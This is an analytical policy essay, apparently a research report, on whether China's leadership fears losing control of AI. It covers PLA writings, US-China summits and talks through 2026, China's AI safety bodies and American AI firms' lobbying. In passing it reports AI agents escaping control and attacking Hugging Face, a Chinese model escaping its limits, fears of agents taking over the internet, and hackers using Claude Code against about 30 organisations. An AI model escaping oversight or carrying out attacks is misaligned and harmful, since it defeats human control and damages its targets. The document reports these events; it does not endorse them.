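China's diplomats have supported human control of weapons in principle while leaving the PLA wide latitude to pursue autonomous weapons. At United Nations talks in Geneva in April 2018, they backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal systems that operate without human control from start to finish, kill indiscriminately, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

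If a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, so it would restrict China very little. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would be allowed. But the definition shows that Chinese officials could describe loss of control quite precisely in a military document, since the last two features amount to a machine that people cannot shut down and that develops in ways they did not foresee.

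China's support for international statements on military AI has declined. In 2023 it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a non-binding call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague. In 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul, but China did not. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

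China's refusal to sign in Seoul is stronger evidence of reluctance than its signature in The Hague is of commitment, because the Hague text required almost nothing. It is harder to single out China for the refusal in Spain. Either government may have disliked the wording, wanted to keep its options open, or been unwilling to commit itself unless the other did too.

### Nuclear weapons and the November 2024 statement

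On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear talks for months and had avoided such a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Two months earlier, China had also declined to endorse the Seoul document, which included similar language on nuclear weapons. Beijing may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, as one great power to another.

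The agreement required neither country to give up an existing plan. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was not prompted by concern that either side was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He called it "a good place to start". Agreeing committed China to almost nothing, but its months of resistance suggest that officials did not regard the words as meaningless.

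The agreement also covers only the final decision. A president who personally decides whether to launch may still be relying on an AI system that has mistaken a satellite launch for a missile attack. The Chinese authors who worried about AI in early warning had identified this danger, which the agreement does not address.

### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Two years later, the Trump administration announced a much broader understanding. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. No written statement from either government confirms the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has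 explained how the agreement would work.

Describing the agreement in the interview, Bessent first spoke of "any" military decisions, then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

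These versions would restrict the two militaries very differently. A rule about any military decision would affect air defence systems that have to fire within seconds, but one about launching major operations would affect hardly anything. A general could order an attack and then let drones choose every target. The PLA writers who expected commanders to supervise machines from "on the loop" could accept this second rule without changing their plans.

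Bessent presented the agreement as a main achievement of the president's trip, so he had an interest in making it sound important. The two leaders may well have said something like this, since Xi often says that AI must stay under human control. But outsiders have only one participant's description of the promise and cannot tell which decisions China thinks it covers. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments had agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A written text of that kind would give outsiders something to check.

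### Fear of failure in battle and fear of superintelligence

Military concern about AI can lead to more military AI, as it does for many of the authors Bresnick discusses. An officer who worries that a drone might attack friendly troops wants a more reliable weapon and will usually ask for better data, more testing and more research, whereas a scientist who worries that a superintelligence might resist being shut down may want nobody to build it at all.

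The two fears do overlap, since both the officer and the scientist would benefit from AI that people can understand, test and switch off. One of Bresnick's examples is a broad warning that humans may be unable to control AI completely and that this could endanger society. The PLA newspaper's January 2025 article on controlling a machine more capable than people also went well beyond battlefield failure. But these are individual writers, and the same journals and newspapers also publish enthusiastic articles about AI.

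The PLA's AI purchases are weak evidence of how seriously China takes catastrophic AI risk, because every large military is trying to use AI, whatever its government believes about catastrophe. The PLA writers whom Kania studied had followed American programmes closely, and Probasco and colleagues compare the PLA's decision software with the American Maven Smart System. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the PLA refused to deploy a promising system because its commanders might lose control of it, but no such case is public.

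Those who see China as a possible partner can fairly point to the fear of escalation in the military journals. Chinese specialists described this fear to each other in detail, and it concerned weapons their own side hoped to use. It gives the two militaries specific topics to discuss, such as how to test AI systems or keep a false alarm from starting a war. Bresnick recommends such talks, though he doubts they would soon produce binding agreements. But this doesn't show that the PLA would give up a useful weapon. CSET's summary of Bresnick's argument describes China as taking growing military risks at sea, in the air and in space while showing reluctance to manage crises with the United States responsibly.

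People who regard China as a rival have good evidence that it wants military advantage from AI. Many of the PLA's requests target American strengths, especially ships, submarines and satellites, and China's proposed limits on autonomous weapons would not restrict most of its programmes. This evidence does not prove that Chinese talk of human control is insincere, because the United States also buys military AI and also declined to endorse the 2026 declaration.

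The journals best fit the view that China's leaders have different priorities. Contributors acknowledge that military AI poses serious dangers but recommend developing it anyway, because they think an inferior military would be more dangerous. Chinese civilian officials often reason the same way about economic growth. But American defence officials have similar doubts about AI's reliability and are also developing it, so this ranking of dangers may reflect the purpose of armed forces more than anything particular to China.

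## How Western observers read China's part in summits, institutes and government talks

China has taken part in the main international meetings on AI risk since 2023, and Western observers have drawn opposite conclusions from most of them. Some think meeting foreign experts has changed how influential people in China see the danger. Others think Beijing attends to gain influence, without committing itself to anything.

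### Bletchley, Geneva and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI. The government invited China despite strong objections because it thought China's presence was critical. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries. The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models.

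Matt Sheehan took the sceptical view that China gave up nothing by signing the summit declaration. China also had a diplomatic reason to attend, since Xi Jinping had launched his own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the summit more weight because of its effect on the Chinese who attended. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes there, and a group of well-connected Chinese experts began to want one too. Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang later advised on the International AI Safety Report, which the British government had commissioned from Yoshua Bengio. The summit therefore seems to have changed what some Chinese experts worked on, even if signing the declaration revealed little about the leadership.

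The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Chris McGuire, Beijing sent diplomats to complain about chip controls, which sceptics take as a sign that China saw the meeting as a chance to bargain. But foreign ministries normally run talks between governments, so the choice of diplomats may show only which ministry was in charge. More hopeful observers can point out that six months later Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. More than two years passed before the governments held another formal dialogue on AI. In September 2026 Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund wrote that recent talks between the two countries had "yielded little other than frustration".

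At the Seoul summit, also in May 2024, the evidence came from a company, Zhipu, rather than the government. Zhipu joined Western developers in promising to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds at which it would act. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris the following February. Singer and colleagues see the domestic safety pledge of December 2024 as a foreign idea adopted in a form that suited China, though Alex Colville thought the companies behind it probably had political content in mind.

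The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have had a mixed record since then. Zhipu failed on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. MiniMax restricted its M4 model, but only after a scare that would have alarmed any company, whether or not it had signed. Nobody outside China knows whether officials encouraged Zhipu to sign or merely allowed it, so its signature is very weak evidence about the state's views.

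### The Paris summit and CnAISDA

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the American government had lost interest in catastrophic AI risk. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Signing made China look cooperative without requiring much of it, because the statement was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI.

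China's more interesting contribution was the launch of CnAISDA at a side event. Singer and colleagues studied the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They found that a small group of experts, most of them at Tsinghua University, had worked towards it for years. The association uses Tsinghua's address and phone number. Andrew Yao brought scientific prestige, and Xue Lan brought experience of advising the government. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, although its website does not mention her. Five months earlier, Zeng Yi had shown a slide at the United Nations that named a similar "research network".

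The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute became public in June 2024, when Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference responded warmly to the American physicist Max Tegmark's comments about one. In July, the Party plenum adopted a clause on AI safety. Several groups then seem to have competed to become the institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute.

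This competition helps explain why CnAISDA is a network, which let the government bring the rivals together without committing to one of them. The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little background in AI. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among so many safety experts.

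CnAISDA has no power to make rules, and it does not test models itself, though several members do. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps because the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

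Singer and colleagues conclude that the state backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. The association represents China abroad but puts no requirements on Chinese developers, so it gives the government a seat at meetings of safety institutes without slowing developers down. Singer and colleagues nonetheless call the founders' concern about catastrophic risk authentic. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris asks for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". By contrast, France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

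The inference about the state is reasonable but not certain. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations, and a government worried about AI might still have started with a network if its agencies were fighting over the job. The lack of money is harder to reconcile with such worry, because a state that feared losing control of AI would presumably have given some staff to a body it had just created to study the problem.

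Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) recorded the results. CnAISDA organised the conference's first plenary session on safety, where Huo Fupeng, an official of the economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that the association had government support. But Premier Li Qiang's published remarks were very similar to those of the year before. The conference also released an action plan that called for joint testing and emergency response but did not name anyone to carry it out.

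The version of the companies' voluntary pledge that CnAISDA reissued at the plenary included a new promise to take part in international dialogues on safety. Concordia AI noted that it dropped earlier references to research on agents and robots. On balance, the conference supported the study's conclusion, since CnAISDA had clearly gained standing but developers had taken on no binding duties.

### The network that China has not joined

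CnAISDA's founders wanted it to work with similar institutes abroad, but it does not belong to their main network. That network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

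China's absence from that list is poor evidence of indifference. The network existed before CnAISDA, and membership depends on the existing members as well as on Beijing. Washington had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's founding institutions, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Some members have been willing to deal with Chinese institutions separately. Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations.

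The network's work also extended to the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Shortly beforehand, the American member said it would use the discussions there and elsewhere to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for its own approach to measurement, according to NIST. China is therefore not alone in wanting influence over testing standards. The summit is more useful for studying who gets into the technical discussions than for judging China's beliefs, because a Chinese delegation could attend it without having a place in the network.

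### A cooperation organisation in Shanghai

China has built its own international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li Qiang proposed it at the July 2025 conference with three loosely worded goals: cooperation on innovation, a narrower AI gap between rich and poor countries, and better coordinated governance. Ma Zhaoxu, the vice foreign minister, invited other governments to help design it. China launched it a year later with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

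Kendra Schaefer, who considers the organisation a bid for influence, told DigiChina that China was betting on countries that cannot afford the best American models and resent having to follow other people's rules. She thought the offer was more attractive than China's earlier, not very successful attempts to found technology bodies, but wanted to see a broader range of members before calling it a success. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, was sceptical of China's promise to respect every country's culture. She doubted that Beijing would support Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own government data and minority languages.

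Xiaomeng Lu interpreted the same week in Shanghai more hopefully. In her view, officials regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were far behind. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing began to recognise that a country that wants to lead has to deal with other countries' worries. Lu left open whether this was strategy or opportunism. If she is right, China's wish to lead could make it more careful, because foreign governments will not follow a country whose models they fear.

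The organisation has so far been more visible in arguments about access to technology than in work on loss of control. Pakistan, one of its founding members, warned the UN Security Council in September that measures in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this to mean American chip controls. Pakistan's foreign minister also told the council that keeping human judgement and control over AI was the top priority, so members can be concerned about both access and control, as China is.

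### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. The atmosphere beforehand was poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists new American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

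The two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and thought the meeting had helped make dialogue on the subject more practical. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reported few major new deals and judged that strategic competition had not changed. Both could be right, since governments often agree to talk when they can agree on nothing else. In July Lu still described the AI dialogue as taking shape.

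### Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York a few days before Xi's state visit. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, so the talks did not openly build on the ones their officials had held in Geneva in 2024.

Each side also explained the other's interest in talks in a way that flattered itself. Bessent had said in June that the Chinese were willing to talk because America was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Neither explanation depends on any concern about safety, and each government could use its own to present talking to a rival as a sign of strength.

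On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg suggests that this let Beijing look like the responsible party, and notes that speakers at the Security Council had used almost the same words a day earlier. The phrase had been in Xi's own governance initiative since 2023, so he was not simply borrowing it from them.

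The two governments then published their accounts of what they had agreed. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the American version. The Chinese version comes from two documents by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and a list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

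| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | On risks and benefits, meeting again by November | On risks and benefits, meeting again in November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Rules and control | Trump wants to leave the technology where it is and says China agrees | Xi says AI must stay under human control and both sides should prevent misuse |

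The accounts match on the dialogue and the channel, so both governments very likely agreed to them. They differ on the name, though the Chinese may have accepted Trump's term in conversation without adopting it in writing. Either way, the dialogue covers AI in general, not only machines far more capable than people.

The bigger difference is over China's view of regulation. Trump said China shared his wish to leave AI alone. The Chinese record contains no such position, and Beijing had published version 3.0 of its safety framework ten days earlier. Trump may have meant only that Xi also opposed a slowdown, which fits what Chinese officials had said that month.

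China's own accounts also become vaguer as they get closer to a commitment. Xi said China's view is that humans should control AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The formal list of results includes only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Loss of control could come up under that heading, but neither government has promised to discuss it.

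American reactions to the summit were restrained. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main aims for the week. According to the ministry's record, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The remark may well be both an offer of cooperation, as those who see China as a partner will read it, and a complaint about export controls, as sceptics will.

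### Shenzhen, November 2026

The presidents held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Catherine Thorbecke, writing in December, Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, again called for AI to stay "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but had not gone into how to define it.

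Trump still opposed international rules, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. An agreement between two governments is compatible with opposing global regulation, so Trump did not contradict himself. But guardrails that neither side has described cannot restrain anybody, and neither can Bessent's claim, a day later, about human involvement in military decisions.

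Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides would draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and that Xi stressed "concrete action" to carry out what they had already agreed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions just before the meeting. If so, China kept talking about AI safety even as the US tightened the chip controls that China most wanted loosened. That counts a little against the idea that Beijing talks only to get chips, though the presidents were also trading tariff cuts and farm purchases, and Xi had many other reasons to attend a summit hosted by China.

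### What attendance can prove

Attending AI summits and government talks gives China influence over the wording of declarations and some knowledge of how rivals test their models. It also helps China present itself to developing countries as a responsible power. A government unconcerned about AI risk would want these benefits too, so China's attendance is very weak evidence that it fears AI.

Attendance can be weak evidence of a government's concern, as the United States shows. It stayed in the network of institutes after Vance's speech in Paris, and it set up a dialogue and an incident channel with China in the same week that Trump told the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Few observers would infer from this that Trump fears losing control of AI, and the same meetings are no better evidence that Xi does, though Xi, unlike Trump, has said publicly that the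 danger exists.

The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of how seriously China takes the risk than any of the summits. Joining it required almost nothing of China, but using it properly would mean telling a rival that a Chinese model had escaped its limits, and perhaps how. An indifferent government would keep quiet about such a failure, as Beijing did in public after the Kimi-K3 incident in August. If China did report one, the American officials who received the report would learn something about China's seriousness, but outsiders would know only if one of the governments told them.

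## What AI companies tell Washington about China

American AI companies have been telling Washington since at least 2017 that China might overtake the United States in AI. They make claims about what China can build and what its leaders want, and much less often about whether anyone there worries about safety. The table compares Anthropic's documents with statements Transformer quotes from two other AI companies and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

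| Company | Chinese capability | Chinese intentions | Chinese concern for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Had already launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (2017) | To build "autocratic, authoritarian AI" (2025) | No claim |
| Meta | Chinese companies could pull ahead if America regulates | Strategic and commercial rivalry | No claim |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Could take the lead if California regulates | "Global dominance" | No claim |
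| Anthropic | Several months behind and short of chips | Technological dominance, repression, military advantage | Some researchers worry, but companies do too little |

An official who read only the first three would learn nothing about whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman made the 2017 claim to US intelligence officials and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no trace of the spending such a project in China would have needed.

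In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House comments on its planned AI Action Plan that mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every policy proposal. OpenAI used competition with China to argue for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. The connection is stronger for some of these proposals than for others. New data centres would add directly to American computing power, but government offices could benefit from AI whatever China did.

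By September 2026 Altman wanted to slow AI development. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which he agreed with Dario Amodei on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also told staff OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools.

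The post does not mention China, so it does not explain how Altman reconciles a slower pace with the rivalry OpenAI stressed throughout its comments 18 months earlier. A year before the post, Greg Brockman of OpenAI joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching the political fund Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

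### Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia

Meta has mostly used China to argue against regulation. After the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government. Chinese companies did come to dominate the facial recognition market, but they had the Chinese state as a customer, and lighter American rules would not have given their American competitors a similar one.

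In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China. The group's chief executive argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". But Chinese developers already had to pass a security assessment, largely a political one, before releasing their models. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for a different reason. He recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, that he feared early legislation would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important risks.

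Nvidia designs the chips that Washington restricts, so it has an interest in selling more of them. The company has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls.

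Sacks's argument depends on how quickly China could replace American chips, which outsiders can partly check. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that forecasts Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If the forecast is right, China cannot replace American chips soon, and Sacks's argument is much weaker. Neither side's argument depends on whether Beijing fears uncontrollable AI.

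### Anthropic's testimony to the Senate

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, was a technology adviser in the Biden White House, and Transformer lists him among the people behind the 2022 chip controls. In December 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. His prepared statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), offers two main pieces of evidence. One is China's "dual circulation" strategy, which he describes as making China independent of the world while making the world dependent on China. The other is Xi Jinping's call, at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies.

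Xi's words show that he wants China to catch up. They are weaker evidence that he plans to dominate other countries, since the leader of any country that is behind might say the same. Chhabra does not mention that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo that month, later warned publicly about losing control of AI.

Chhabra's account of Chinese capability is more balanced. He says China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and has a manufacturing base more than twice the size of America's. But he also says the best American AI chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that production of American-designed chips is probably about a hundred times as large. He bases these figures on congressional testimony by Trump administration officials.

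His best evidence of hostile behaviour comes from Anthropic's own systems. In September 2025 the company detected hackers using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and judged with high confidence that they were working for the Chinese state. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attack, in which the hackers manipulated an American model, is good evidence that China will use AI to spy, but it is not evidence that Chinese leaders are careless about losing control of AI.

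On safety, Chhabra says only that leading Chinese laboratories do not usually publish details of their tests for misalignment, "to the extent they are being conducted at all". He cites the evaluation group METR's list of company policies. His wording leaves open the possibility that the laboratories run tests privately, and he makes no claim about what Chinese officials believe.

### The argument of *2028*

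Anthropic published its fullest case in May 2026, in the paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026), the company was in a legal battle with the US government at the time. It released the paper while Trump was in Beijing. The argument has six steps:

1. AI that transforms the economy and warfare may arrive by 2028. Anthropic describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center".
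2. The countries that build it first will shape the rules for its use. The Party could automate repression that now depends on human enforcers, and could put new military abilities into the field within weeks.
3. Computing power is the most important ingredient, and America and its allies have far more of it.
4. Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models.
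5. If Washington closes those routes, it may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lead would then tend to grow, because better models help to build their successors.
6. A large lead would reduce the pressure on American companies to skip safety work, and would give Washington more influence over AI safety in China.

In the second scenario, Washington does not act and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China then adopts AI faster than its rivals and sells cheap, "good enough" systems abroad, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment.

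The third and fourth steps have the best support. Anthropic cites a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally buy for use in China, and complaints from Chinese executives about a shortage of computing power.

The first two steps are more speculative. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that people in AI governance have been saying since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and that the paper assumes new abilities will spread almost immediately. The Chinese military's purchasing notices give some support to the second objection, since most are for small experiments.

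Anthropic acknowledges in the paper that a growing number of people in China's labs and policy community worry about AI safety, but says this has not made Chinese safety practices as good as American ones. It cites the small number of published tests and DeepSeek's poor resistance to jailbreaks. It also cites an outside assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction than American models did. This evidence concerns researchers and companies, and Anthropic does not consider whether Party leaders share the researchers' fears, though the paper's sixth step is about persuading those leaders to cooperate.

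### Whether a large lead would help safety talks

Anthropic writes that the prospects for productive engagement with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It argues that the United States could use its lead to reward cooperation on AI governance and trade, and that neither side's companies would be in a race so close that caution put them at a disadvantage. It gives no past example. Scott Bessent's remark that the Chinese would talk "because we are ahead" supports the claim a little, though he was also defending his own policy.

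However, an American lead that brings China to the talks might make it less willing to accept limits once there. Salib's objection to any deal that keeps China in second place applies directly to Anthropic's first scenario, in which China falls steadily further behind. A large lead could also frighten Beijing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became lasting.

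In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. The American lead in AI was probably well under a year at the time, so the talks did not require a 12-month lead. But neither government accepted any limit on its AI development, and the talks don't show whether a longer lead would have produced one.

### Pacing the frontier

In June 2026 Amodei was still writing about AI mainly as a source of national power. He wrote that a country facing a rival whose AI was three years ahead would be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but made no claim about whether China cared about AI safety.

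The next month he signed a petition with more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Critics accused the signatories of trying to capture regulators, virtue signalling and being naive about China, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all three complaints. According to the Center for American Progress, the petition does not define how to slow development. It therefore leaves open the hardest question about China, which is what Beijing would have to accept and who would check that it complied.

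In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

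In the second step, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, Amodei wrote, those projects would take the lead and "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoided those risks, he added, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but thinks Amodei does not show how a better model would lead to military domination. A country also needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones.

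Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of implying, without evidence, that people in China do not care about alignment. Amodei's sentence is about projects, not people, and the sparse safety results from Chinese companies give it some support. The words "carefully preventing" are harder to defend, because Amodei admits earlier in his essay that less severe incidents similar to OpenAI's had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. In a later interview with CBS News, he called his position on China "hawkish" and said the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons, since "even the Chinese don't want that".

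The essay's request for tighter chip controls drew a more pointed objection from the Chinese policy observer Xiang Ligang. He saw a contradiction in seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow China down, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The two are compatible in Amodei's plan, because a longer lead gives American companies more time to slow down safely. But the export controls make Beijing less likely to cooperate on the plan's third step.

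The numbers in Anthropic's documents are also consistent with each other, but only if the controls work. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In May, the company had hoped for a lead of about that length, but the lead it estimated then was "at least several months", which would allow only a much shorter slowdown.

Anthropic's view of self-improving AI has changed more clearly. The company's *2028* described models that help build their successors as a way for America to turn its chips into a durable lead. In September Amodei gave the same process as his first reason to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. American companies that accept such limits would give up part of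 the advantage that Anthropic had expected self-improving AI to bring.

Amodei's language on China also softened slightly that autumn. In November he restated the third step as the United States pursuing "international coordination with China on AI safety" while keeping export controls, and he welcomed the new incident channel. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland's plan therefore depends much more than Amodei's on what Beijing believes.

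### What the companies stand to gain

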